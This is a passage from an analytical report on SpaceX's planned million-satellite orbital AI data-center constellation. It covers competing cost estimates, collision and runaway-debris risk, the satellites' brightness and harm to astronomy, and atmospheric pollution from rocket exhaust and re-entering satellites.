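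Van Berkel's estimate of launch costs is more favorable to orbit. At Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $2 billion to launch at $200 per kilogram, a small sum compared with the $35–60 billion for a data center on the ground. Van Berkel also expects lower running costs in orbit and finds that only training would be far too expensive, because the laser links are slow. But Van Berkel accepts Musk's figure for weight and leaves out the cost of building the satellites and any allowance for failures.

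The three analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they assume different weights and count different costs:

| | Weight per kilowatt | Costs counted in orbit | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's researchers | about 20 kg | Launch at $200/kg | Electricity on the ground | Roughly equal by the mid-2030s |
| Turyshev | 40 kg | Launch, construction, communications, operations | Building, power and cooling | Launch and construction must cost under $250–1,000/kg |
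| van Berkel | 10 kg | Launch at $200/kg; effect of slow links on training | A whole data center | Inference promising, training at least 100 times dearer |

All three treat cheap launch as necessary. Only Turyshev's model includes the cost of building the satellite, which in the example above is five times the cost of launching it at $200 per kilogram. His model is therefore the best test of Musk's claim, even if SpaceX's satellites turn out to be lighter than he assumes.

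### "Up to 100 times"

Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, gave a much higher figure. She told a conference in Napa Valley that data centers in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* (November 8, 2026). She advised the industry to "explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial". In her view, the United States has enough power, and the bottlenecks are permits and the studies that utilities require before connecting a new site.

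TechRadar reports no calculation behind the number. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies he considers overvalued, read it as $5 trillion per gigawatt, or $5 million per kilowatt. Mass-produced satellites should cost far less. Even with Turyshev's weight, today's launch price and $1,000 per kilogram for construction, the total is about $210,000 per kilowatt, including chips. To reach $5 million, construction would have to cost about $120,000 per kilogram. A specially built prototype could conceivably cost that much, and Corio did say "up to", but the figure is a poor estimate for satellites from a factory that makes dozens a day.

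Her statement can still be consistent with Google's research, because Corio may have been describing what a data center in space would cost now, while the researchers were describing launch prices in the mid-2030s. Beals told NPR on the day of the October launch that he did not expect orbit to become cheaper within five years. The people at Google who have spoken about cost therefore all seem to expect orbit to become cheaper only after 2031, at least two years later than Musk's last deadline. Their caution is more credible because Alphabet owns a stake in SpaceX.

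The investment site TIKR used Corio's figure to estimate how long a satellite would take to pay for itself. SpaceX's finance chief had told investors in October that new computing equipment earns back its cost in less than a year at current rental prices. TIKR calculated that the payback time would rise to as long as a century at 100 times the cost, and to about a decade at ten times the cost. A satellite that lasts five years would not earn back its cost in either case. In the $200 example, however, building and launching a kilowatt costs only 13% more than building one on the ground, so the payback time would hardly change until failures began to reduce the income.

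### What SpaceX told investors

In April, SpaceX warned investors in a draft of its prospectus that its work on orbital computing was at an early stage and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires companies to list such risks, and listing them also protects companies from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence of what SpaceX's managers believe.

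Some warnings in the June version are more specific. The most important for the cost comparison is that "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." Without it, SpaceX expects to launch some early satellites, but more slowly and at a higher cost. The company also doesn't usually insure its satellites or rockets, so it would bear the full loss if a launch destroyed 47 racks of Nvidia chips, which would cost about $200 million at $35,000 per kilowatt.

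SpaceX also warns that its satellites have a shorter useful life than the computers inside them, so some chips may burn up in the atmosphere while they still work. The worked example doesn't include this difference, since it assumes chips run for five years in both places. If chips on the ground ran for seven years, the yearly cost there would fall from $12,100 to about $10,100 per kilowatt, making orbit less competitive on cost.

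SpaceX writes in its prospectus that nobody has operated, or tried to operate, AI computing in orbit, but Starcloud had launched its Nvidia H100 seven months earlier. SpaceX may have meant computing on a commercial scale, which is still untested.

### Customers so far

Anthropic is the only large AI company that SpaceX has publicly named as interested in joining its orbital plans. In May 2026, when the two companies announced a deal for computing on the ground, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) stated that Anthropic had also "expressed interest in partnering to develop multiple gigawatts" of compute in orbit. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes the companies as exploring the possibility. SpaceXAI's announcement contains no price, date or promise to buy. An order for two gigawatts would take about 17,000 AI1 satellites.

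The terms for computing on the ground are much firmer. According to the prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at the Memphis sites, with a lower fee in the first two months. After the first three months, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

Google's contract is also for computers on the ground. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that it runs from October 2026 to June 2029. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) gives a start date of October 2025, but its total of about $30 billion fits only the later date, since 33 months at $920 million is $30.4 billion. Google could cancel after a one-month grace period if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30, 2026. For computing in orbit, Google buys launches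 from SpaceX but is more a future competitor of Starmind than a customer.

These contracts suggest that data centers in orbit may be profitable even if they cost more than those on the ground. Google pays about $8,400 a month per GPU, more than twice what Anthropic pays, perhaps because the chips it rents are newer. If those chips draw as much power as Nvidia's GB300s, the rent comes to roughly $50,000 per kilowatt per year. That would cover the example's cost in orbit even at today's launch price. The more typical contracts that Nishball and colleagues describe bring in $12,000–13,000 per kilowatt per year, which covers the cost on the ground but is well below the $19,000 cost in orbit if launches cost $200 per kilogram.

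However, high rents are a reason to put chips in orbit only if SpaceX can't power them on the ground, because chips it can power there could earn the same rent in Memphis at a lower cost.

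## Whether a million satellites would crowd orbit

Some arithmetic supports Musk's claim that space is enormous and won't get crowded. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which answers objections to Starmind, gives the volume between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers, the band in SpaceX's application, as 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers. A million satellites spread evenly through it would be about 100 kilometers apart. If everything were scaled down so that each 70-meter satellite was the size of a car, the next one would be six kilometers away.

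SpaceX also calculates that Starmind would occupy 0.005% of the band's volume. It imagined a tube one kilometer wide around every orbital path and added up the volumes. Its plan at the time had 1,544 paths, each about 45,000 kilometers long, so the tubes total about 55 million cubic kilometers and the percentage is right. SpaceX concludes that several systems of similar size could share the band.

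### Why volume is misleading

These figures ignore the satellites' motion. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7.5 kilometers every second and circles the Earth in little more than an hour and a half. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculate that two satellites on randomly oriented orbits meet at about 10 kilometers per second on average. For satellites that don't steer, the expected number of collisions is:

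hits per satellite = satellites per cubic kilometer × collision area × relative speed × time

Two satellites collide if the center of one passes through a certain area around the center of the other, called the collision area. At a speed of 10 kilometers per second, a satellite with a collision area of 1,000 square meters would sweep through about 316,000 cubic kilometers a year. A million satellites in a band of 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers would have 1.1 million cubic kilometers each, so each satellite would be in about 0.3 collisions a year.

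An area of 1,000 square meters is modest for Starmind. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in May that each satellite would have a total area of 800 square meters and weigh 3 tonnes, compared with the 2.1 tonnes implied by its target for AI1. Two such satellites tumbling at random would have a collision area of about 1,600 square meters, by a formula that Thiele and colleagues describe.

Since each collision involves two satellites, the whole fleet would start with about 140,000 collisions a year, or one every four minutes. This number grows with the square of the fleet's size, because doubling the fleet doubles both the satellites at risk and the objects each one can hit. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell told Scientific American that 100 times as many satellites would mean 10,000 times as many close approaches "in the absence of careful station keeping".

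The FCC authorized Starmind to operate at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX's May plan uses only three layers within that range, at 550–585, 686–744 and 946–1,002 kilometers.

| Where a million satellites fly | Average spacing | Hits per satellite per year, without steering | Collisions in the fleet |
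|---|---|---|---|
| 500–2,000 km, as in the application | 103 km | 0.3 | one every 4 minutes |
| 500–1,002 km, as authorized | 68 km | 1.0 | one a minute |
| Only the three layers in the May plan | 46 km | 3.3 | one every 19 seconds |

Starmind's narrow bands leave more of the orbital region to other operators. They also make its layers about 11 times as dense as an even spread would be, although SpaceX says they minimize local density. At about one satellite per 100,000 cubic kilometers, the layers would be some 50 times as dense as the main Starlink shell that Thiele and colleagues measured in 2025.

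### Lanes, steering and dead satellites

These collision rates assume that satellites fly at random, which no operator allows, so they are not a forecast. Starmind's satellites would fly in thin shells stacked about 1.3 to 2 kilometers apart. Each sun-synchronous shell would have two rings of roughly 5,000 to 5,800 satellites each, spaced eight or nine kilometers apart. Satellites in the same ring travel in the same direction at nearly the same speed, so one that drifts approaches its neighbor slowly.

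The shells tilted 30 degrees to the equator are harder to manage. Each would have 30 rings of 333 satellites, and these rings cross. SpaceX would have to time the satellites so that no two reach a crossing at the same time, and use small thruster firings to maintain that timing.

Steering is for avoiding the collisions that the lanes don't prevent. Operators share the predicted paths of their satellites, along with the uncertainty in each prediction, and radar supplies paths for objects that can't report their own. A Starlink satellite uses this information to calculate the chance of a collision and moves automatically if the chance is too high. But steering alone could not protect a million satellites on random orbits, so most of the safety has to come from the lanes. To have less than one collision a decade in the evenly spread example, steering would have to prevent all but about one in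 1.4 million collisions.

A dead satellite can neither stay in its lane nor steer. Air resistance slowly lowers it through the shells below, where working satellites have to dodge it. Two dead satellites can't dodge each other:

| Share of the million satellites that are dead | Dead satellites | Collisions a year between dead satellites, spread over 500–2,000 km | The same, within the three layers |
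|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 14 | 165 |

Ten times as many dead satellites cause 100 times as many collisions with each other, so Starmind's safety depends heavily on how many satellites fail and how long they stay in orbit. The estimate again assumes random directions and an area of 1,000 square meters, and it leaves out collisions with working satellites and old debris.

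### Starlink's record

SpaceX has the best data on avoiding collisions, since it operates more than 10,000 of the roughly 15,000 working satellites in low orbit. In July SpaceX (2026) reported to the FCC that its Starlink satellites had made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. The newer satellites averaged about 46 maneuvers a year each.

Starlink satellites made 148,696 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the previous six months, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. They made 144,404 in the six months before that, which was already well above the preceding total. But de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered the risk at which its satellites move, so that earlier rise is weak evidence of how much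 more dangerous orbit had become. Starlink satellites now move when the chance of a collision exceeds three in ten million, while the usual industry threshold is one in 10,000.

So most of these maneuvers avoided only a small chance of collision. If every risk had been exactly at SpaceX's threshold for maneuvering, skipping all 207,152 maneuvers would have caused only about 0.06 collisions on average. Some of the risks were certainly higher, but the number of maneuvers mainly reflects SpaceX's caution.

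SpaceX also reported 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as planned. Nineteen happened because the prediction of the other object's path was late, inconsistent or inaccurate, and the other three because the US military's data-sharing website was down. Five involved the same retired NASA probe with long booms, which radar tracks poorly.

Three more involved satellites launched on a Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket on December 10, 2025. The satellites entered Starlink's shells before anyone had properly checked their paths against other traffic. Michael Nicolls, who leads Starlink engineering, said one passed about 200 meters from a Starlink satellite.

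If each of a million satellites maneuvered 46 times a year, the fleet would make about 1.5 maneuvers every second. At Starlink's rate of one failure in about 9,400, about 4,900 maneuvers a year would fail to reduce the collision risk as planned. Very few of those would end in a collision, and computers can handle the calculations for that many maneuvers. Missing and inaccurate information is a harder problem, and better software on Starmind can't fix it. Thiele and colleagues cite a study that found errors of up to 40 kilometers in estimated positions immediately after a maneuver, and SpaceX complains that many Chinese and Russian operators don't share their satellites' paths or their contact details.

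SpaceX's record on dead satellites is very good. In March it said it had only one inactive satellite in orbit. The July report lists four that lost the ability to maneuver properly between late March and mid-June, one of which had already burned up. It also lists at least two older satellites that SpaceX had begun to bring down and could no longer contact. Counting only the four, the rate is about 0.07% a year, or about 700 dead satellites a year in a fleet of a million.

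Starmind may not match that rate, because its satellites would have pumps, a large radiator and much larger solar wings. SpaceX also keeps the rate low by retiring Starlink satellites when it expects trouble, well before they fail. Retiring an AI1 satellite early would throw away about $4 million of chips.

Some satellites shed debris when they fail. In December 2025, Starlink 35956 lost contact, vented its propellant and released a small number of trackable pieces. It was low enough to burn up a month later.

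### If the steering stopped

Thiele and colleagues use a measure called the CRASH Clock to show how much orbit depends on this constant work. It is the expected time to a possible collision if every satellite stopped maneuvering and lost control of its orientation. They divide low orbit into shells one kilometer thick, count the objects in each, and apply essentially the same calculation as above to every combination of satellites, rocket stages and tracked debris.

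The clock was at 164 days at the start of 2018, before the large constellations. It fell to 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. At 2.5 days, there is a one-in-three chance of a possible collision within the first 24 hours.

The clock counts a possible collision when two satellites pass within 10 meters of each other, or when a satellite passes within five meters of a piece of debris. Whether such a pass is a hit depends on how the solar panels are turned. With smaller distances based on average satellite areas, the June 2025 figure was 23 days instead of 5.5, and the 2018 figure was 701 days. By either measure, the figure fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier value in seven and a half years.

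In today's constellations, the lanes provide little protection once the satellites stop steering. Thiele and colleagues simulated the real orbits of all tracked objects and found that the rate of close passes was within a factor of two of the estimate for random orbits. Starmind's sun-synchronous rings might do better, since their satellites move together, but its crossing rings at 30 degrees resemble Starlink's.

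A solar storm is the most likely cause of trouble across all of low orbit. It heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites by amounts that are hard to predict. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of all working satellites in low orbit maneuvered within three days, which made collisions very difficult to predict. Errors in position can reach several kilometers in such conditions, a large fraction of the distance between satellites in one of Starmind's rings. A storm in 1859 was at least twice as strong as the one in 2024.

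### Runaway debris

In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA described how satellite collisions could lead to more collisions. When two satellites collide, they break into fragments that spread out along and around their old orbits. Some fragments hit other satellites and create more fragments. If collisions produce debris faster than air resistance removes it, debris keeps accumulating even if nobody launches anything else.

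Hugh Lewis, the Birmingham professor who doubts that AI1's cooling is reliable, calculates in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) how large a constellation can be before collisions set off a runaway chain of breakups. In his model, a fragment can shatter a satellite if it has at least about 1/1,250 of the satellite's mass, which is 2.4 kilograms for a Starmind satellite. He assumes that each breakup produces 112 fragments that heavy. If, on average, more than one of them shatters another satellite before falling to Earth, the breakups multiply. That happens when each fragment's chance of shattering a satellite is above about 0.9%.

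Lanes don't help much against fragments, which cross them at every angle. Satellites can dodge the larger pieces once radar has found them, but low orbit contains more than a million objects of one to ten centimeters, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). Most of these are too small to track reliably. A 40-gram piece moving at seven kilometers per second carries about a million joules, enough to disable a satellite without shattering it.

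Altitude matters because it determines how long a fragment or a dead satellite stays in orbit. Even at several hundred kilometers there is a trace of air, which slows an object until it sinks into thicker air and burns up. SpaceX estimates that a dead Starmind satellite would come down in 1.2 years from 550 kilometers and 1.6 years from 568, so an extra 18 kilometers adds a third to the time. From 700 kilometers it would take perhaps a decade. From 1,000 kilometers it would take many decades, so debris accumulates there instead of clearing within a few years as it does in low orbits.

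Lewis's assumptions are generous to SpaceX: orbit is empty except for Starmind, steering removes 99% of the collision risk, only 1% of satellites fail during their lives, and all the others steer themselves down until they re-enter. Starmind still exceeds the runaway limit. At 700 kilometers, Lewis puts the limit at about 17,000 satellites similar to today's Starlinks. SpaceX's May plan would put up to 66,000 sun-synchronous satellites in each 10-kilometer layer near that height. Modeling the larger Starmind satellite doesn't change the outcome.

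This is the strongest evidence against Musk's claim, but it comes from a simple model. "Runaway" means that debris would grow without limit over infinite time, so the result doesn't show whether serious trouble would take 20 years or 200. SpaceX might also do better than 99%, though Lewis considers real steering less effective than that. In an earlier model by Lewis and Kessler, the objects in orbit in March 2025 already exceeded the limit between 520 and 1,000 kilometers. Lewis now thinks that model was probably too pessimistic because it assumed that no satellite could steer.

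Thiele and colleagues agree that a runaway would take decades to centuries to develop. They compare the short-term effect of a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which caused lasting damage but did not stop shipping. Operators could keep flying satellites but would face a higher risk of losing them.

### The busiest orbits

The dawn-dusk orbits would be the most crowded because everyone who wants constant sunlight has to use them. SpaceX's May plan allows up to about 599,000 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits, presumably dawn-dusk ones. (The maximum sizes of all the plan's satellite groups add up to 1.2 million, but the total may not exceed one million.) The sun-synchronous satellites would fly in 108 rings, and one would pass any given point on a ring about every second.

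Other companies want the same orbits for data centers. Starcloud has applied for about 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600. Cowboy Space Corporation wants up to 20,000 in dawn-dusk orbits between 700 and 1,000 kilometers, a range that includes most of Starmind's upper two layers.

A dawn-dusk satellite can cross the equator northward at dawn and southward at dusk, or the other way around. Two satellites orbiting in opposite directions at the same height meet almost head-on over the equator, at about 15 kilometers per second. Operators could avoid this by agreeing on one direction for each height, as pilots do with flight levels. Satellites in other sun-synchronous orbits, including many that photograph the Earth, would still cross the rings near the poles on every orbit.

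Competitors would have room at other heights. Starmind's layers leave gaps of about 100 and 200 kilometers between them, and the space above 1,002 kilometers would also be free, though debris lasts longest there. An operator that wanted the same heights as Starmind would have to fit in with rings that would already be full. Peter Plavchan, an astronomer at George Mason University, said on social media that occupying most of the usable orbits first amounts to a territorial claim, Scientific American reports.

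SpaceX replies that it has never sought exclusive use of any orbit. Amazon, which is building a rival internet constellation, warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX called this absurd and said it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without a significant constraint on launch times. Amazon has a commercial reason to object, but SpaceX's experience with 10,000 satellites is weak evidence of how a million would affect launches.

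### Lower orbits and disposal

SpaceX's most convincing answer is to fly low. It plans to begin with shells below 600 kilometers, which could hold up to about 200,000 satellites. New satellites would start lower still, so any faulty ones would fall quickly. At the end of their lives, satellites below 600 kilometers would steer themselves down, keeping enough fuel for about 60 avoidance maneuvers. A Starlink satellite makes about 40 a year, and the descent takes roughly three months, so the reserve looks ample.

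Even there, the risk looks larger for a fleet than for a single satellite. SpaceX calculates that a satellite that fails below 600 kilometers has a 0.03–0.07% chance of hitting a large object on its way down. If 1% of 200,000 satellites failed, that would mean about one collision. Toson (2026), in *A simplified engineering algorithm for collision risk assessment and classification*, finds that assessing satellites one by one can understate a large constellation's collective risk by a factor of more than 100.

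The estimate also leaves out the solar wings, which make up 700 of the satellite's 800 square meters. SpaceX says its tests showed that Starlink panels produce very little debris when something hits them. That is a reasonable argument about debris, but producing less debris doesn't make a collision less likely. If the risk grew in proportion to area, including the wings would raise the estimated risk about eightfold.

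More than four-fifths of the planned places are above 600 kilometers, where SpaceX's case is much weaker. In May, SpaceX had not given the FCC a collision analysis for those shells, but it promised one before launching to them. At Starlink's failure rate, nearly 300 satellites a year would fail in the layer near 1,000 kilometers. After 30 years there could be almost 9,000 dead satellites there, close to the 1% in the table above.

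SpaceX wants the option of moving old satellites from these heights into higher orbits or into orbit around the Sun, instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere. Neither method works for a satellite that has already failed. Leaving Earth orbit takes a speed change of more than three kilometers per second, at least 60 times the 50-meter-per-second minimum SpaceX promises to reserve for disposal. Moving satellites to a higher orbit is easier, but they would stay there for centuries or longer.

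Replacing satellites would add traffic, since each year 200,000 new ones would have to climb through the lower shells and as many old ones would have to come down. At the speeds Lewis assumes, about 150,000 would be in transit at any moment, ten times the number of working satellites in low orbit today. SpaceX's current satellites climb faster than that, and at their speed fewer would be in transit.

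SpaceX's decision to lower its Starlink satellites also supports the concern about altitude. During 2026 it is moving about 4,400 of them from 550 to 480 kilometers because there is less debris to hit at the lower altitude, according to *SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites*. If 550 kilometers is worth leaving for safety, it makes little sense to consider 1,000 kilometers safe for hundreds of thousands of larger satellites.

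Musk is right that a million satellites would fit in orbit, and SpaceX has shown that it can steer 10,000 satellites safely. A much larger fleet below 600 kilometers is plausible if its satellites are as reliable as Starlink's, because dead ones would fall within about two years. But his statement that space won't get crowded is wrong for the constellation SpaceX plans. Most of its satellites would fly where failed ones accumulate for decades, in layers dense enough that a short loss of control could cause collisions.

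## Effects on the night sky and the atmosphere

In the June video, Musk said the satellites are "so tiny you can't even see them", according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He was comparing them with the Earth to make his point about crowding. The remark would be wrong about the night sky, where people would see a satellite 70 meters across and 700 kilometers overhead as a point of light. It would span about a third of the smallest angle the human eye can resolve, but stars also look like points and are visible because they are bright enough.

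### How bright a satellite looks

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, and a lower number means a brighter object. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. The brightest stars are around magnitude 0, Venus reaches about −4, and the faintest stars visible to the naked eye from a dark place are around 6.

A satellite shines by reflected sunlight. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, estimate its magnitude V by treating it as a matte sphere:

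V = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀[(2aA / 3π²) × ((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)] + 5 log₁₀ R + dimming by the air

The first number is the Sun's magnitude. A is the satellite's area in square meters, a is the fraction of light it reflects, and R is its distance from the observer in meters. φ is the angle in radians between the Sun and the observer, as seen from the satellite. It determines how much of the sunlit side the observer sees, as with the phases of the Moon.

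Boley and colleagues calculate a satellite's brightness from the area SpaceX gave the FCC, 800 square meters, and assume that the satellite reflects 20% of the light. For a satellite 700 kilometers overhead, with the Sun on the horizon, the formula gives magnitude 0, as bright as the brightest stars. Doubling the area would make the satellite 0.75 magnitudes brighter, and doubling the distance would make it 1.5 magnitudes fainter. In September, SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites might be as large as 1,500 square meters.

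Flat panels that face the Sun usually look fainter from the ground than the reference sphere because they reflect much of their light back toward the Sun, but they can flash when the angle is right. Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) modeled the panels, radiator and body separately in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory*. Their satellites are typically around magnitude 6, with flashes of magnitude 2 to 4, even though they assumed 400 kilowatts per satellite and therefore far more panel area than the June design of AI1 needs.

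### Structures as wide as the Moon

The astronomer Geoffrey Marcy describes much larger objects in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, a March 2026 paper. Each would supply five gigawatts from a solar array four kilometers square, about 500 kilometers up. The array would span 0.4 degrees, nearly as wide as the full Moon. To estimate its brightness, Marcy started with Starlink's V2 Mini satellites, which have 105 square meters of panels and appear at magnitude 6 to 7.5. An array 140,000 times as large should be about 13 magnitudes brighter, or −7 to −5.5, several times brighter than Venus.

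Dozens of these structures would form a chain from north to south. People would see them for about 90 minutes after sunset and 90 minutes before sunrise, and more faintly in daylight. Each one would hide stars for a few seconds as it passed.

SpaceX doesn't plan anything like this. The company would need about 42,000 AI1 satellites to supply five gigawatts. Marcy's method still gives a useful estimate of their brightness. The satellites in SpaceX's May plan have 700 square meters of panels, almost seven times as much as a V2 Mini, so they should be about two magnitudes brighter. That would make them magnitude 4 to 5.5 at Starlink's height, or about half a magnitude fainter at 700 kilometers.

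The three methods disagree by several magnitudes, but all of them put at least some of the satellites within reach of the naked eye.

### Bright rings at dusk and dawn

Most satellites in low orbit are visible only for a while after sunset and before sunrise, when the ground is dark but sunlight still reaches objects several hundred kilometers up. Later in the night, the Earth's shadow covers most of the sky overhead, and satellites passing through it are dark.

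A dawn-dusk satellite stays in constant sunlight for most of the year, and during that time it shines at any hour of the night for anyone who has it above the horizon. In its eclipse season, it passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. Boley and colleagues find that around each solstice, a section of one of Starmind's two sets of dawn-dusk rings would be dark. Each ring stays over the line between day and night while the Earth turns beneath it. For an observer at middle latitudes, the ring is highest around 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. solar time. After 6 p.m., the Earth's rotation carries the observer away from the ring until it sinks below the western horizon. By Marcy's geometry, this takes about 1.7 hours for satellites at 700 kilometers and two hours for those at 1,000.

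In summer the Sun is still up at 6 p.m., so daylight hides much of the ring. In winter the sky is already getting dark when the ring is at its highest. Near the poles the ring never sets, and Boley and colleagues calculate that communities in northern Canada could see satellites around the clock in midwinter. The satellites in orbits tilted 30 degrees would mostly affect the tropics and middle latitudes. From 50 degrees north or south, they would rise no more than about 10 degrees above the horizon.

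This table gives the model's count for the whole sky at 6 p.m. in midwinter, 30 degrees from the equator:

| Brighter than magnitude | Starmind satellites | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,100 | 1 at most |
| 3 | 66,000 | 56 |
| 5 | 98,000 | 500 |
| 7 | 110,000 | 4,000 |

These counts are for an unfavorable hour and season, and for a case in which SpaceX launches 1.2 million satellites instead of one million and does nothing to darken them. If the satellites are closer to magnitude 6, as Jangid and colleagues expect, most would be invisible from a city and barely visible from a dark site.

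On average, about 5% of satellites at an altitude of 700 kilometers are above the horizon from any given place on Earth. For the full Starmind constellation of a million satellites, that is about 50,000, though many would be in the Earth's shadow during the night. In Information Age's *How Elon Musk's 1 million AI satellites would impact the sky* (2026), the astronomer Michael Brown expects hundreds above the horizon from anywhere on Earth, which is too low for the full constellation.

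### What telescopes would lose

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is especially vulnerable to satellites because its camera covers an area of sky seven times as wide as the full Moon. It takes repeated 30-second exposures to find anything that moves or changes. A satellite crossing the field during an exposure leaves a bright streak.

Jangid and colleagues simulated a year of the Rubin Observatory's observations with 998,240 satellites in the upper layers of SpaceX's planned constellation. On average, about 20% of exposures would contain a sunlit satellite, and on the worst nights more than 80% would. About 6% of exposures would have a streak bright enough to saturate the detector, which destroys the data in those pixels, but 82% would lose no pixels.

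The damage would be mostly in twilight, when Rubin takes a quarter of its images. A typical twilight exposure would contain about 100 streaks. Twilight exposures would lose 6.9% of their pixels on average, and more than 90% in the worst cases. Twilight images matter for finding asteroids that orbit close to the Sun, including some that could hit the Earth. Rubin typically needs six observations to identify a new object. If each has a 6.9% chance of falling on lost pixels, all six would be usable only 65% of the time. Extra exposures could make up for some of this, but they may come too late for something that flares up once and fades. Jangid and colleagues note that the observatory loses more observations to bad weather and other problems than it would to satellites.

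Mallama and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy*, reach a similar conclusion from 32 million measurements of real satellites, rocket stages and debris. With a million satellites in orbit, they expect streaks for several hours each night in nearly all images that are exposed for a few seconds and cover a few degrees of sky.

Satellites may also brighten the whole sky, which would hide faint galaxies even between the streaks. Jangid and colleagues find that moonless twilight skies could become more than ten times as bright, but *Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026) estimates the added light at only 0.1–0.2% of a dark sky's brightness. The lower estimate includes only the light that the air scatters from magnitude 7 satellites, while the higher one seems to include light coming directly from the satellites.

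By a rough calculation, direct light from 50,000 sunlit satellites of magnitude 6 would make a dark sky about half as bright again, since such a sky gives off about as much light in total as 100,000 stars of that magnitude. A tenfold increase would require much brighter satellites, or a telescope pointed where they cluster. Jangid and colleagues think this effect may be worse than the streaks, and call for more detailed work.

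AI1's radiator would pose a further problem for infrared telescopes because it would give off its 120 kilowatts of heat as infrared light, whether or not it was in sunlight.

### Darker, tilted or fewer satellites

In March, SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that reducing brightness was "a core design criterion" for its orbital data centers and that its goal was magnitude 7. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) recommends that limit for satellites up to 550 kilometers. Higher satellites should be fainter because they cross a telescope's field more slowly and leave more light on each pixel, so the limit at 700 kilometers is about 7.3.

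To meet the IAU brightness limit, satellites at magnitude 6 would have to become about three times fainter, and the matte sphere at magnitude 0 about 800 times fainter. Boley and colleagues acknowledge that SpaceX has made its Starlink satellites dimmer, but say satellites in general remain well above the limit. Starmind's satellites would have to be fainter than Starlink's despite having several times the area.

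Tilting the solar panels can keep the brightest flashes away from an observatory, and a panel turned 20 degrees from the Sun loses only 6% of its power. But tilting doesn't remove the satellite's ordinary glow, and a flash turned away from one observatory may hit another.

Lower orbits would help in the middle of the night, when more of the satellites would be in shadow, but much less in twilight. The IAU recommends staying below 600 kilometers, but most of Starmind would fly higher.

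Cutting the number of satellites by 90% would reduce Rubin's average twilight loss by only about two-thirds, from 6.9% to 2.3%, because a single bright streak can ruin a large part of an image.

Reaching magnitude 7 would mostly solve the problem for people looking up without a telescope. The satellites would still be bright for Rubin, which can detect objects ten million times fainter in a single exposure. The limit is meant to keep streaks from causing false signals elsewhere on the detector, but the pixels under a streak are lost even if the satellite meets the limit.

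### Rocket exhaust

Each Starship launch burns about 5,000 tonnes of methane and liquid oxygen. A little over a fifth of that is methane, and burning it produces roughly 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2,500 tonnes of water vapor.

The exhaust also contains soot, which does more harm high up than near the ground. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone, it can stay for years, absorbing sunlight and warming the air. In 2022 Christopher Maloney and colleagues simulated rockets that released 10,000 tonnes of soot a year there. In the simulation, parts of the stratosphere warmed by 0.5–2°C, and the ozone layer thinned.

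Methane burns more cleanly than the kerosene in Falcon 9, but how much soot engines as large as Starship's produce is poorly known. If they produce one gram of soot per kilogram of methane, Musk's goal of 10,000 launches a year would release about 11,000 tonnes, close to the amount in the simulation. At a tenth of a gram, the total would be 1,100 tonnes. Some of the soot would be emitted low enough for rain to remove it. Because the range is so wide, measurements of Starship's exhaust would be more useful than further modeling.

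### Metal from burning satellites

When a satellite burns up, much of its aluminum turns into tiny particles of aluminum oxide, or alumina. These drift down over years into the ozone layer, where chlorine compounds react on their surfaces and release forms of chlorine that destroy ozone. The reactions don't consume the alumina, so one particle can support them many times. Brown writes that satellites already leave far more aluminum, titanium, copper and lead in the upper atmosphere than meteors do.

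Replacing a fifth of the million satellites each year means 200,000 re-entries, or about one every two and a half minutes. In 2024 José Ferreira and colleagues estimated that a 250-kilogram satellite produces about 30 kilograms of alumina, or 12% of its weight. The table applies that share to Starmind and includes a high case in which satellites are 40% aluminum and all of it burns. For comparison, a 2025 simulation by Maloney and colleagues used 10,000 tonnes of alumina a year.

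| Satellite weight | Mass re-entering each year | Alumina at 12% | Alumina in the high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 tonnes (target for AI1) | 420,000 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes | 320,000 tonnes |
| 3 tonnes (SpaceX's filing in May) | 600,000 tonnes | 72,000 tonnes | 450,000 tonnes |

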